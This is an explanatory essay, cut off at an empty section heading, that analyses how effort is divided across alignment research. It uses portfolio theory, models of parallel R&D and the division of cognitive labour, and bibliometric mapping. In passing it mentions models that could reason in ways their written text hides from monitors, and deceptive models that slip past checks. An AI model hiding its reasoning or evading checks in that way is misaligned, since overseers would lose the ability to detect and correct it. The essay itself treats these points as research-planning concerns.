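# Assessing the alignment research portfolio with science policy methods

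## What a research portfolio is and why alignment has one

Alignment research is technical work meant to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems act as intended and not cause serious unintended harm. Researchers disagree about the field's boundaries, and some disagree about what alignment means. The field grew from a handful of people in the 2000s to several hundred in 2025. They work at AI companies, universities, non-profit organisations and government institutes, and pursue dozens of lines of research. Science policy, the study of how societies fund and steer research, has methods for judging whether effort is spread sensibly across a field. Science policy researchers developed these methods mostly in areas like medicine, energy and agriculture.

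Alignment research varies widely, as four lines of work show. Interpretability researchers try to find out what a trained neural network computes internally, so that someone could check a model for deception without relying on what the model writes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training pushes the first model towards answers that the second scores highly. Agent foundations is closer to mathematics and philosophy. Its proponents want exact definitions of terms like "goal" and "agent" because they doubt that anyone can make a much more capable system safe without them. Multi-agent safety studies interactions among many AI systems, which might collude or escalate a conflict even if each behaves well alone.

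An agenda is a line of research that shares a method, an aim or a group of people and spans several papers or organisations. A research portfolio is the whole set of projects or agendas that a funder or a field supports, judged together. Wallace and Rafols (2015) point out in *Research Portfolio Analysis in Science Policy* that a portfolio generally results from research activity rather than from a prior strategy. A research programme, by contrast, has projects that share objectives and a timetable from the start. In this sense, alignment has a portfolio whether or not anybody planned it.

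Nobody planned the alignment research portfolio as a whole. AI companies staff their own safety teams, governments run institutes, of which Britain's AI Security Institute is among the largest, and many academics choose their own topics. Perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide make grants for AI safety, handing out hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and probably more than half of the philanthropic money comes from a single foundation, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). RoRI's *Portfolios*, the page of a project that the Research on Research Institute ran from 2023 to 2025, says there is little evidence on the relative benefits of funders choosing topics and researchers choosing their own.

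*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is probably the closest thing to a common overview. Dozens of researchers helped revise it, along with developers, officials and civil society groups. It collects points of broad agreement but doesn't oblige anyone to fund them. An agenda that most experts think hopeless would also probably be left out of such a document, whatever its merits.

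### The size of the field

The usual unit for the size of a research field is the full-time equivalent (FTE), one person's full working time. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, a 2022 forum post, put AI safety at about 300 FTEs in technical work and 100 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. Its author counted again in September 2025 and found about 600 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs.

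Both figures are sums over a list of organisations. For the 2025 count, the author searched the web, partly with an AI research tool, for groups that work on AI safety. The author then estimated each group's FTEs from its staff page, LinkedIn and published output, and describes this step as an intuitive guess. After a reader noticed that one organisation was listed twice, the corrected technical list had 604 FTEs at 67 active organisations. The author also fitted a growth rate of 21% a year to the technical FTEs. That rate is less reliable than the total because the model assumes that every organisation has had its present staff since it was founded. It therefore includes 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, which overstates the size of the early field and understates its growth since then.

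Readers raised a more basic objection, that the count covers only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, while plenty of safety work happens elsewhere. It leaves out academics whose groups have another label, as well as many Chinese institutes. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group listed with 10 FTEs, estimated that it had closer to 18 technical staff. Others thought the figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were too low. The count is also too high in places, mainly for non-technical work. It includes 25 FTEs for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, though someone who works there guessed that only about a quarter of the centre's work bears on the most advanced AI. One commenter noticed that each revision had raised the figures for past years and suggested that the present total is too low by 50 to 100%.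 That estimate extrapolates from very few revisions, but the technical count does seem too low.

No reliable count for 2026 seems to exist, and a review of hiring in the field that spring listed it as missing data. The same review estimated that research fellowships, the short training programmes through which many people enter the field, would produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026. Even if most of them leave, or were already in the 2025 figure, a total of 600 is probably well out of date.

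### Gaps, duplicates and neglected bets

When judging a portfolio, the split of researchers across areas matters more than the total. In the 2025 list as first published, organisations filed under interpretability have 122 FTEs in total, those under multi-agent alignment have 11, and the active ones under agent foundations have 8. These numbers are crude because the list puts each organisation in only one category, so all 40 of Anthropic's safety researchers count as interpretability. But misclassification alone cannot explain a ratio of about fifteen to one between interpretability and agent foundations.

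Whether this ratio is bad depends on which fault one suspects. One possible fault is a gap, meaning an important problem that little or no current research addresses. Multi-agent safety is a possible gap, since it has 11 FTEs while companies are putting large numbers of AI agents to work alongside one another. But that figure leaves out anyone who studies the subject under another name, for example in economics or distributed computing, so the gap may not be real.

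Redundancy is effort that adds little because others already do nearly the same work. If five teams, unaware of each other, each built a test of whether models refuse dangerous requests and used much the same questions, four of the tests would be largely redundant. Deliberate replication does not count as redundancy, so a sixth team could rerun one of the tests to see whether the result held without its work being redundant. Wallace and Rafols likewise want a portfolio to leave room for duplication that checks a result or tries a slightly different path to it.

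A neglected bet is an agenda with a low or unknown chance of success whose payoff would justify more effort than it gets. Agent foundations is the obvious candidate. Its critics think its mathematics will never apply to real systems. Its supporters reply that if it did, the results would hold for systems far more advanced than today's, and that eight people working on it is very few given that possibility. According to the 2025 list, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, long the best-known organization doing this work, ended its technical research in 2024 and took up advocacy.

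Another possible fault in a portfolio is correlated failure, in which several agendas fail together because they rest on the same assumption. Counting the researchers on each agenda does not reveal it. Suppose three teams build different monitors that all read the reasoning a model writes down before it acts. If models come to reason in ways that the written text does not reflect, all three monitors stop working at once, so funding all three does not reduce this risk.

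### From shares to science

Correlated failure is also where the portfolio idea began. Markowitz (1952), in *Portfolio Selection*, asked how an investor should divide money among securities. He rejected the rule that one should simply maximise expected return, because an investor who followed it would put everything into the security with the highest expectation, and no spread of holdings would ever be better. In its place he weighed return against risk. Let Xᵢ be the share of the money in security i, μᵢ the expected return of that security, and σᵢⱼ the covariance of securities i and j, meaning their correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. The portfolio then has

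E = Σᵢ Xᵢμᵢ (expected return) and V = Σᵢ Σⱼ σᵢⱼXᵢXⱼ (variance).

A portfolio is efficient if no other offers less variance without a lower return, or a higher return without more variance. Investors choose among the efficient portfolios based on their preferences.

A portfolio's expected return is the weighted average of its holdings' expected returns, but its variance also depends on the correlation between each pair of holdings, so the risk of a holding depends on what else the investor owns. Markowitz's example was a portfolio of sixty railway securities, which he thought poorly diversified because firms in one industry tend to do badly at the same time. By his formula, sixty equal, uncorrelated holdings have less than 2% of the variance of a single one. If every pair has a correlation of one half, the figure is 51%, and adding more railways cannot bring it below 50%. The paper won Markowitz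 a share of the 1990 Nobel Memorial Prize in Economics, as McConnell notes in the textbook *Economics*.

Companies applied the idea to research and development (R&D), and a management literature on how to do this grew from the 1960s. Bozeman and Rogers (2001), in *Strategic management of government-sponsored R&D portfolios*, describe a survey of 35 leading firms that found three main goals: the highest value for the whole set of projects, a balance between risky and safe projects and between long and short ones, and a fit with business strategy. Such a firm keeps revising its list of projects, and speeds up or cancels them as it learns more. Xconomy's *Managing Research as an Investment Portfolio* (2011) gives the example of PARC, the laboratory that Xerox founded in Palo Alto. PARC expected its "Core" programmes to make money in the current year and treated its "Options" like start-ups,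 whose leaders had to propose what they would need to reach the next milestone.

Governments began to view their research as a portfolio later, often when money was short or its distribution had shifted. Wong (1998), in *Managing DOD Research and Development Portfolios*, offered the US Department of Defense a way to see how its efforts were distributed and where it could rely on technology developed elsewhere. This followed years in which science and technology funding fell by an average of 15% a year. McGeary, in *Recent Trends in the Federal Funding of Research and Development*, addressed the concern that US federal research had become "imbalanced" as biomedicine grew relative to most of the physical sciences and engineering.

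Bozeman and Rogers doubted that the corporate version would work in government. Of the firms' three goals, they thought only balance suited government. A public manager has no rate of return to maximise, cannot quickly reshuffle grants and contracts, and must work within annual budgets and answer to politicians with conflicting aims. They also quote the policy scholar Harvey Averch, who says that in practice agencies pick projects one at a time until the money runs out, without asking what each adds to those already chosen. A foundation that judges alignment proposals as they arrive will do the same unless somebody compares each one with the others.

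Drawing on 24 case studies of projects that the US Department of Energy had sponsored, they suggested counting the skills and contacts people gain from a project alongside its papers and patents. This matters for alignment because the field trains many newcomers. A project that produces a minor paper and three capable researchers may have been a good use of the money.

### Where the financial analogy breaks down

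Wallace and Rafols reviewed how companies, agencies and scholars use the term "portfolio" and concluded that the financial analogy cannot carry over to public research as it stands. Their main reason is that financial portfolio analysis needs one kind of return and a decent estimate of its likelihood, and public research often has neither. Virologists, for example, may be seeking a drug, a vaccine or a better diagnostic test, and might accidentally release a virus. These outcomes have no market price, people value them differently, and the odds of each are very uncertain. An analyst who combines them into one "return" is therefore making an unstated choice between competing values.

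Markowitz made his method conditional on reasonable estimates of returns and covariances, and did not try to explain how investors should form them. Investors in shares at least have a price history to work from, but alignment has no record of which agendas worked on systems far more capable than people. Any estimate of the covariance between interpretability and agent foundations would therefore be a guess, even if it looked precise.

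Research projects also change one another's value. Markowitz notes that the result assumes returns that do not depend on the investor's own portfolio. This assumption is nearly true of shares but very often fails in research. For example, a tool that reliably detected deception inside a model would make training on human feedback more useful, and a second copy of the tool would add very little. This objection seems weaker than the one about values, at least against the corporate version, because writers on corporate R&D already try to allow for interactions between projects. Wallace and Rafols cite that literature and want public funders to take these interactions seriously too.

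Alignment researchers all want to avoid roughly the same disaster, which arguably makes their field closer to finance than virology is. But they agree only in broad terms. A researcher who fears that a single system will seize control and one who fears a slow loss of human influence to many systems will value the same result very differently.

Wallace and Rafols keep one part of the portfolio idea, the habit of looking at the whole, under three conditions. One is that the funder should keep a diversity of research lines, for two separate reasons. Pursuing several routes to one outcome, such as different technical paths to a vaccine, is a hedge against any of them failing. Pursuing several outcomes, such as vaccines, hygiene and surveillance, makes sense because people disagree about which is worth most. In alignment, funding two rival interpretability methods is diversity of the first kind,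 while funding multi-agent safety as well is more like the second.

The second condition is that someone examines how research options connect to the outcomes people want. We usually know something about this connection. To use their own example, research on mosquitoes is more likely to help against malaria than research on asteroids. Alignment is harder to assess because an agenda's critics and supporters often disagree about whether it is likely to help.

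The last is to compare whole portfolios, including the interactions between projects, instead of ranking projects. Wallace and Rafols expect this to work best at a middle scale. A country's entire science is too broad for anyone to see the interactions, while specialists can directly judge a few projects on one narrow topic. A field with some hundreds of people and dozens of agendas seems about right. Wallace and Rafols add that specialisation by one organisation can be good for the combined portfolio, so a company that does mostly interpretability is not a problem in itself, but would be if every other organisation made the same choice.

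These are principles, and Wallace and Rafols call their evidence on how agencies use portfolios limited, since it came from documents and not from watching anyone at work. But MAPREPORT, the European Union project that helped to fund their paper, also applied the approach to real fields and found a pattern that nobody could have seen by reviewing grants one at a time. CORDIS's *New methods to better assess research portfolios in science* reports the project's finding that obesity research worldwide concentrates on biology and medicine, with relatively little on public health or psychology.

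The best method for assessing a portfolio depends on whether analysts can estimate the odds and whether people agree on the goals, the same two issues that make the analogy imperfect. The grid below follows one that Wallace and Rafols adapted from earlier work on risk, with typical methods added.

| | People agree on the goals | People disagree on the goals |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts can estimate the odds | Risk: financial models of cost and return | Ambiguity: expert scores on several criteria |
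| Analysts cannot estimate the odds | Uncertainty: several routes to the same goal | Ignorance: maps of the research, comparison with needs, open deliberation |

The top left corner fits some public research. The US National Research Council, for example, valued six federal energy programmes by having expert panels build decision trees of technical and market outcomes, then comparing the expected benefits with and without government support. This was possible because energy savings have a price and engineers can estimate rough odds of a better gas turbine. Most alignment research, however, belongs in the bottom row, and a good part of it in the bottom right corner. Assessors therefore have to use maps, inventories and expert judgement for much of what finance does with formulas.

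Such evidence has to show which important problems almost nobody works on, where teams duplicate one another's work to no purpose, and which agendas are unlikely to succeed but deserve more people than they have. Finding neglected problems requires a list of problems to compare with the list of projects. Finding duplication requires knowing the projects in some detail, including those that companies do not publish. Even a perfect inventory would not be enough to identify the agendas that deserve more people, because somebody still has to judge how likely each agenda is to succeed and how much its success would be worth.

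## What theory says about dividing research effort

Even a funder who knew how likely each alignment agenda was to succeed would have to decide how many teams to assign to each. Assigning every team to the agenda most likely to succeed is often a mistake, as a small example shows.

In a hypothetical example, ten teams can each work on agenda A or agenda B. The probability that an agenda is viable, meaning that its approach can work at all, is 0.5 for A and 0.2 for B. Each team on a viable agenda succeeds with probability 0.3, independently of the other teams, and no team on a nonviable agenda succeeds. Only one team needs to succeed. If n teams work on A, the probability that at least one of them succeeds is 0.5 × (1 − 0.7ⁿ), or about 0.49 if all ten work on it.

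If three of the ten teams move to B, and whether A is viable has no bearing on whether B is, the seven teams on A produce a success with probability 0.459 and the three on B with probability 0.131. The chance of at least one success is then 1 − (1 − 0.459)(1 − 0.131), or about 0.53, and no other split does better. Splitting the teams helps because adding teams to one agenda has diminishing returns. If A is viable, nine teams already have a 96% chance of at least one success, and if it isn't, a tenth team cannot help. The tenth team adds only 0.006 to the overall chance of success if it works on A. It would add 0.031 on B, five times as much, even though B is less likely to be viable.

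Markowitz's investors diversify to reduce risk, and may have to accept a lower expected return. Here, splitting the teams raises the chance that at least one succeeds, so even a funder who doesn't mind risk should split them. But this holds only because one success is enough. If every success were worth as much as the first, all ten teams should work on A, where each has an overall chance of 0.15, compared with 0.06 on B.

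### Bets that fail together

The result changes if B can work only where A does. Perhaps both agendas need a model's internal workings to be simple enough for people to understand. B is still viable with probability 0.2, but the split of seven and three now succeeds with probability 0.47, which is worse than putting everyone on A. The teams on B can succeed only in cases where the teams on A would probably have succeeded without them. This is correlated failure, and it can matter more than the exact split, as the chances of at least one success show:

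| Teams on A and B | A and B unrelated | B viable only if A is | B viable only if A is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| 7 and 3 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.58 |

Diversifying helps only when the agendas fail for different reasons. A funder therefore most needs to know how likely B is to be viable if A is not. Putting three teams on B breaks even when that chance is about 5%, so B can be strongly correlated with A and still deserve some support. But the chance can be below 5% even when the two agendas use different methods and employ different people. For example, neither a tool that reads a model's internals nor a test of its behaviour helps if the company that owns the model ignores the results.

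The best split also depends on the number of teams. With four or fewer, all of them should work on A, even if the agendas are unrelated, because each extra team on A still adds a lot. With five, putting one on B becomes worthwhile, but only barely.

### Starting several projects and stopping some

The example fixes the split once, but a funder can also start several projects and drop some later. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) modelled this choice for RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force. Nelson concluded that rival projects should run side by side in the early, cheap stages of development. This makes most sense when the advance sought is large, nobody knows which alternative is best, and prototypes cost little compared with the finished system.

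*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) works through an example from a 1961 article by Nelson, in which the Air Force develops a new fighter aircraft. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Tests then show whether the design is good or poor. A good design needs another $50 million and 20 months of development, and a poor one needs $100 million and 50 months. Each design has a 40% chance of being good. On average, the aircraft costs $90 million and takes 58 months with one prototype, and costs $88 million and takes 50.8 months with two developed in parallel. The second prototype more than pays for itself because it makes the Air Force less likely to end up with a poor design. Further prototypes save time but raise the total cost. If each month of delay costs $1 million, the best number is three.

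Scherer points out that Nelson left out an obvious alternative, which is to build one prototype at a time and start another only if the last one was poor. With up to three attempts, this plan costs $80.4 million on average, less than any of the parallel plans, but takes 65.7 months. Building three prototypes at once is worthwhile by comparison only if a month of delay costs more than about $540,000. Scherer also thinks Nelson should have derived the cost of delay from the benefits that a finished project would produce. A funder should support more approaches when those benefits are greater and when each approach is less likely to succeed.

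The atomic bomb is probably the best-known case. In 1942, US officials backed five ways of producing fissile material, each expected to cost about $100 million, and took four of them into production. The one they dropped, the centrifuge, had been among the favourites less than a year before. Scherer notes that the apparent ranking of the five methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943, so backing only the early leader could easily have gone wrong.

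### Why a risky option can deserve the first try

A funder who can pay for only one project at a time has to choose an order. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) gives the example of a company that wants a cheaper way to make a product. One technology, alpha, would save it either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Another, omega, would save 240 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise. Alpha also costs less to develop (15 against 20) and takes one period instead of two, with interest at 10% per period. Developed alone, alpha is worth 55.5 on average and omega 19.7. Yet the company should start with omega, because that plan is worth 56.3 on average, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha. The company can skip the expense of alpha if omega succeeds and can still develop alpha if omega fails.

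Weitzman's general rule gives each option a reservation price. This is the sure reward that would leave the searcher indifferent between stopping with it and paying to try the option as well. If trying an option takes no time, its reservation price z solves

c = E[max(x − z, 0)],

where c is the cost of trying it and x is the unknown reward. The searcher tries the option with the highest z first, and stops once the best reward so far exceeds the reservation price of every option left. Bad outcomes have no effect on z, since a searcher who gets one can move on, but a small chance of a very large reward raises it. With delays included, omega's reservation price is about 58 and alpha's about 56.

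This supports neglected bets less than it may seem to. Trying omega first improves the result by less than 1%, and losing alpha would hurt the company far more than losing omega. Omega goes first only because its prize is bigger. An option that costs c and pays R with probability p, and otherwise nothing, has z = R − c/p, so if every option offers the same R, the searcher should start with the one that has the highest probability of success per dollar. Supporters of agent foundations therefore have to argue that its success would be worth more than success elsewhere, not just that the agenda is risky.

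### Letting scientists choose

In much of science, researchers choose their own approach. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, asks whether they will divide their effort sensibly. The main example shows how individually reasonable choices can divide it badly. A community of chemists wants to know the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, or they can guess and build models, which is less likely to work. If each chemist picks the more promising method, they all choose crystallography. If only model-building can succeed, they will never find the structure.

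To find the best division, Kitcher uses return functions, which give the probability that a method delivers the answer if n people work on it. One version is

p(n) = p(1 − e^(−kn)),

where p is the method's chance of success with unlimited workers and k measures how quickly it responds to more of them. The ten-team example has this form, with e^(−k) equal to 0.7. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that the two methods cannot both succeed, as in the right-hand column of the table. With N workers, the best number on the more promising method is then

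n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k.

For the ten teams this gives 6.3 on A, and the best split in whole teams is six on A and four on B. The formula also implies that the better method should have (ln p₁ − ln p₂)/k more workers than the other, however large the community is. In the example that is fewer than three teams, so a community of a hundred teams should divide almost evenly. At that size, however, more teams would help either method very little, so the exact split hardly matters.

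Kitcher then supposes that the chemists care only about winning a prize for the discovery. If a method succeeds, everyone using it has the same chance of the prize, so a crowded method becomes less attractive. If all ten teams use A, each has a 0.049 chance of the prize, and a team that moves alone to B has a 0.06 chance, so one team moves. A second team stays, because moving would lower its chance from 0.053 to 0.051. With nine teams on A and one on B, the community's chance of success rises from 0.49 to 0.54, about halfway to the best possible 0.59.

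Science has something like this prize in the priority rule, which gives credit to whoever makes a discovery first and little or none to those who come second. *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (Strevens 2003) argues that the rule is especially good at allocating effort where a second success brings society little extra benefit. But *Herding and the quest for credit* (Strevens 2013) examines several ways in which one research programme could end up with far too many people despite the rule. For example, if scientists favour a programme beyond its merits, competition for credit slows the crowding without undoing it. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* models a similar problem among competing companies, where uncertainty justifies some duplication but firms may produce too much of it.

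The priority rule probably has a weaker effect on alignment than on academic chemistry. Employees of AI companies work on what the company needs, and junior researchers work on what a fellowship or grant will fund. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, argues more generally that institutions inside and outside science also shape the division of effort. If a few companies and one large foundation prefer the same agenda, individual ambition will do little to correct them.

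### Mavericks, followers and stubborn minorities

Kitcher's chemists have a fair idea of each method's odds, but the scientists that Weisberg and Muldoon (2009) simulated in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* discover how good an approach is only by trying it or by watching others. Each square of a grid represents one approach to a topic, and the square's height represents how significant the approach's findings would be. The grid is flat except for two hills. Some scientists ignored one another, "followers" preferred approaches that others had already tried, and "mavericks" avoided those approaches. Groups of followers did worse than scientists who ignored one another, and groups of mavericks did far better than either. Adding mavericks to a group of followers also made the followers more productive.

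Part of this seemingly strong argument for funding mavericks came from programming errors. In *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015) checked the original code and found mistakes in two of the three strategies. According to the published description, scientists who worked alone should have kept walking across flat ground, usually in a straight line, but in the program they stood still 98% of the time. Groups of these scientists took 6,075 steps on average to find both peaks, while groups that walked in straight lines took 1,855. Groups that wandered at random until they reached a hill took 249, though they had the advantage of knowing which way was up.

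Alexander and colleagues also found that some uniform groups outperformed mixed ones, and that on more rugged landscapes scientists benefited from learning from one another only in particular circumstances. Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, attributes other results of the original model to implausible assumptions and offers a revised model in which a mix of explorers and followers can do better. So mavericks may well help, but that depends on the shape of the landscape, which nobody knows for alignment.

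Related models examine how much scientists should tell one another. *Diversity and the division of cognitive labor*, a survey of the field, treats Zollman's work as one of the main strands. In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), Zollman discusses the cause of stomach ulcers. In 1954 a large study found no bacteria in patients' stomachs, and most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria were responsible. The idea was correct, but it did not regain support until the 1980s. Zollman simulated scientists who repeatedly choose between two methods, see their own results and those of their contacts, and use whichever method currently looks better. If everyone sees all the results, the whole group may abandon the better method after a run of unlucky ones, and then nobody produces the data that would correct the mistake. Groups with fewer connections reach agreement more slowly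 but are more often right. Stubborn scientists can protect a group in the same way. Groups benefit from transient diversity, in which scientists keep using different methods long enough for the evidence to accumulate and then converge. A group that is both stubborn and poorly connected may take too long to agree.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) tested the model under a wider range of conditions. It found that fewer connections between scientists helped only when learning was hard because there were few scientists, little data in each round and two methods of nearly equal quality. Otherwise, more communication did no harm and sped up agreement. A small alignment agenda with noisy experiments could plausibly fall in the hard range, but that is a guess and would be a poor reason for researchers to withhold results. A funder can get much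 of the same protection against settling early on the worse method by continuing to fund a few dissenters.

### How well the assumptions fit alignment

All these models need some way to recognise success. Kitcher assumes that any answer is clearly right or wrong, and Nelson's test flights reveal which kind of design the Air Force has. In alignment, a model might pass every test and still behave badly in a situation that nobody tested. Suppose a team working on an agenda that isn't viable has a 10% chance of reporting a false success. If all ten teams work on A and it isn't viable, there is a 65% chance that at least one reports a false success. A developer who trusts that report may be worse off than one with no result at all. Some teams should therefore check the others' results, but competition for credit gives them little reason to. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) argues that the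 priority rule systematically discourages replication, and that the case for the rule depends on strong assumptions about whether findings hold up.

Poor tests also weaken the advice to start many projects and drop most of them. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* describes parallel work as attractive if its early stages can reduce uncertainty substantially. A pilot study on today's AI models may reveal little about much more capable ones. If so, a funder would have to support several agendas for longer than the paper's model suggests, or drop some without good evidence.

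The models also mostly treat research projects as substitutes, but agendas may complement each other. A safe system might need both a good training method from A and a reliable check from B. In that case, putting all ten teams on A guarantees failure, and the best split is five and five, even though A is much more likely to work. Correlation also becomes an advantage. With five teams on each agenda, the chance that both succeed is 0.07 if their viability is unrelated, and 0.14 if B is viable only where A is. A funder therefore needs to know whether two agendas are alternatives or parts of one solution before considering how correlated they are. Many pairs probably fall in between, like two drugs that cure overlapping groups of patients.

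When time is short, there is more reason to work on agendas in parallel, since trying one after another may take too long. A deadline also makes slow agendas less attractive. Weitzman's rule has no deadline, but if the company had time for only one period of development, omega could not finish and alpha would be the obvious choice. Someone who expects very capable AI within two years has a similar reason to pass over agent foundations. But a funder who is unsure about the date should keep some slow agendas going, since they could still produce useful results if there is more time.

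Finally, some alignment results also advance capabilities. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback made language models better at following instructions and so more useful as products. Such a result may lead companies to adopt a safety method sooner, but may also leave less time to solve the remaining problems. Weitzman's model can represent an extreme version of this downside, in which trying an option might cause an accident that ends the search and destroys all the rewards. If we ignore delays, a 5% chance of such an accident would lower omega's reservation price from 140 to 107. Nobody has a reliable estimate of this chance for any alignment agenda, and an agenda's critics and supporters may disagree about whether its effect on capabilities is harmful at all.

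### The case for uncorrelated bets

The argument for diversity is most concrete when applied to the methods for checking a single model. Reis and La Cava (2025), in *Towards Integrated Alignment*, divide alignment into behavioural approaches, which look at a model's inputs and outputs, and representational ones, which examine its internal workings. They say that most efforts use only one kind, and that developers should check a model with different methods from those they used to align it. They compare the danger of using the same methods for both to clearing a room of insects. A cleaner turns on the ceiling light and removes all the insects still in view, but others have run under the sofas, where an inspector who relies on the same light won't find them.

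The arithmetic for combining checks is the same as for the teams. If each of two checks misses 20% of deceptive models, together they miss 4% when their errors are unrelated and 20% when both miss the same models. But combining checks also increases false alarms. If two unrelated checks each raise a false alarm on 5% of honest models, at least one of them will do so on almost 10%. Reis and La Cava acknowledge this problem, along with higher computing costs and the difficulty of interpreting several methods at once. Their evidence is preliminary. In one experiment, four teams looked for the hidden objective of a specially trained model, and one team found it with a combination of behavioural and representational methods, but this single success does not show that the combination was necessary.

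They also want the two research communities to share conferences, terms and databases, which should reduce accidental duplication. If Zollman is right, though, sharing could also make researchers converge too early, so a funder who encourages integration might want to protect a few groups that disagree with the majority.

Other advocates of diversity want to fund a much wider range of work. They argue that as money for AI safety grows, the main danger becomes overlooking good projects rather than wasting money on bad ones. Grantmakers have to justify their decisions in advance, so they tend to choose work that is easy to explain and assess, and a whole portfolio may come to depend on one idea of what alignment is. These advocates would support people who see alignment as a matter of relationships or democratic institutions as well as those who see it as a matter of control. They suggest small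 grants, made by many independent people, with a review after six to twelve months.

The reasoning is broadly sound, though experiments are needed to test whether funders really avoid unfamiliar work. Its weak step is the inference that agendas based on different worldviews will have uncorrelated outcomes. A citizens' assembly and an interpretability team have little in common intellectually, but both fail if a company deploys a dangerous model before either can influence the decision. An unusual agenda also needs some chance of working, though that chance can be small. In the ten-team example, with nine teams on A, the tenth should go to an unrelated agenda if that agenda has more than about a 4% chance of being viable.

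### The case for concentrating

The argument for spreading out depends mostly on diminishing returns, which may not set in straight away. Kitcher's other return function rises slowly, then quickly once a method has a critical mass of workers, and then slowly again. Suppose that an agenda needs 20 people to realise its full prospects. On this curve, ten people would realise half of those prospects and one person less than 1%. A funder who supports one person on each of 20 agendas would get very little from any of them. If the community is too small to realise the full prospects of even one method, Kitcher finds that everyone should work on the most promising one.

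The same curve gives less reason to concentrate researchers once the leading agenda is large. After the twentieth person, further recruits add nothing, while an agenda with eight people is on the steep part of the curve, where each newcomer adds a good deal. Nobody has measured this curve for any part of alignment. Critical mass is a good reason not to scatter single researchers across dozens of topics, but it does not justify adding people to the biggest agenda.

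Correlated failures can also favour concentration. If nearly every agenda depends on developers having enough time and being willing to act on warnings, the agendas will tend to fail together, and backing more of them provides little insurance. A funder might then do better to fund the agenda with the best odds, or to fund efforts to secure that time and willingness. Funders who rank agendas by importance and tractability are also likely to concentrate their funding, because a ranking usually leaves out how the agendas' failures are related.

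A single funder has a better case for concentrating on one research agenda than the whole field does. If nine teams already work on agenda A, and agenda B is unrelated, a funder who can pay for one more team should put the entire budget into B. Dividing it in the ideal proportions of seven to three would mostly fund more work on A. But if ten funders reason this way independently, B gets all ten new teams, although two of them would do more good on A. Each funder therefore needs to know what the others are funding and what they are about to fund.

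## How a map of research papers is made

Funders rarely disclose everything they support, but most researchers publish papers, and a paper's reference list shows whose work it builds on. A bibliometric map is a picture of a field that analysts compute from papers' citations, words or authors. They choose a database, decide which papers belong to the field, link the papers, sort them into clusters, label the clusters, and then add figures such as growth or each country's share. Their choices at every step can affect what looks like a gap in the research.

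*Keeping Pace with the Frontier* (Murdick and Klavans, 2026), a chapter for the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), describes a current version of the method. Murdick and Klavans want to give research funders a more detailed and more frequently updated view than labels like "AI" allow. They cite a government review of 79 US programme managers, which found that these officials identify research directions mainly through conferences, reading, workshops and colleagues.

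### Choosing the papers

Murdick and Klavans use OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work. Many older maps use Web of Science or Scopus, two commercial databases. Ràfols, Wallace and colleagues (2016) warn in *Exploring (mis)alignments between science supply and societal needs/demands* that gaps in these databases' coverage bias the results. The problem is probably worse for alignment than for most fields, because many alignment researchers publish on forums or company websites, which such databases cover poorly.

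The simplest way to select papers is by keyword, but a search for "alignment" also returns genetics papers about matching DNA sequences, and it can miss a paper on deceptive models that never uses the word. A trained classifier can do better. People mark some papers as relevant or irrelevant, and a program learns from those labels to sort the rest, so its selection also reflects those people's view of where the field ends.

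Analysts can instead cluster all of science first and then pick out whole clusters. Murdick and Klavans did this for large language models by searching each cluster's most prominent phrases for terms like "GPT" and "BERT". They had to exclude clusters about the Grooved Pegboard Test and a liver enzyme, which are also abbreviated GPT. After thirteen rounds of checking, partly by AI models, they estimated that at most 5% of the selected clusters were wrongly included. That figure does not cover relevant clusters that the search missed.

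### Linking the papers

Direct citation links two papers if one cites the other. Co-citation links them if later papers cite both, and bibliographic coupling links them if they cite the same earlier work. Analysts can also link papers that share words in their titles and abstracts. A newer method uses text embeddings. A language model turns each abstract into a long list of numbers, and abstracts with similar meanings get similar lists.

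The type of link can change the answer even for four papers. In this hypothetical case, the numbers stand for older papers:

| Paper | Subject | Reference list |
|---|---|---|
| A (2023) | Finding signs of deception inside a model | 1, 2, 3 |
| B (2023) | Finding signs of harmful requests inside a model | 1, 2, 4 |
| C (2025) | A monitor for deception that uses A's method | A, 5, 6 |
| D (2025) | A monitor for harmful requests that uses B's method | B, 5, 6 |

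A and B share references 1 and 2, so their coupling strength is 2. C and D share references 5 and 6, and no other pair shares any. Bibliographic coupling therefore groups A with B and C with D, which gives one cluster on interpretability and one on monitors. Direct citation groups A with C and B with D, which gives one cluster on deception and one on harmful requests. Both maps are reasonable, but deception has no cluster of its own on the first, so a funder might mistake it for a gap in the research.

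Co-citation gives no links until later papers appear, which is a serious drawback in a fast-moving field. If a 2026 survey of interpretability cites A and B, those two gain a link, while C and D remain unconnected. Linking papers by shared words could produce either map, depending on whether "deception" or "monitor" gets more weight.

Murdick and Klavans recently switched from direct citation to bibliographic coupling. For 2018, this gave them about 14% more clusters, but they could predict citations slightly less accurately.

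### How the algorithm groups them

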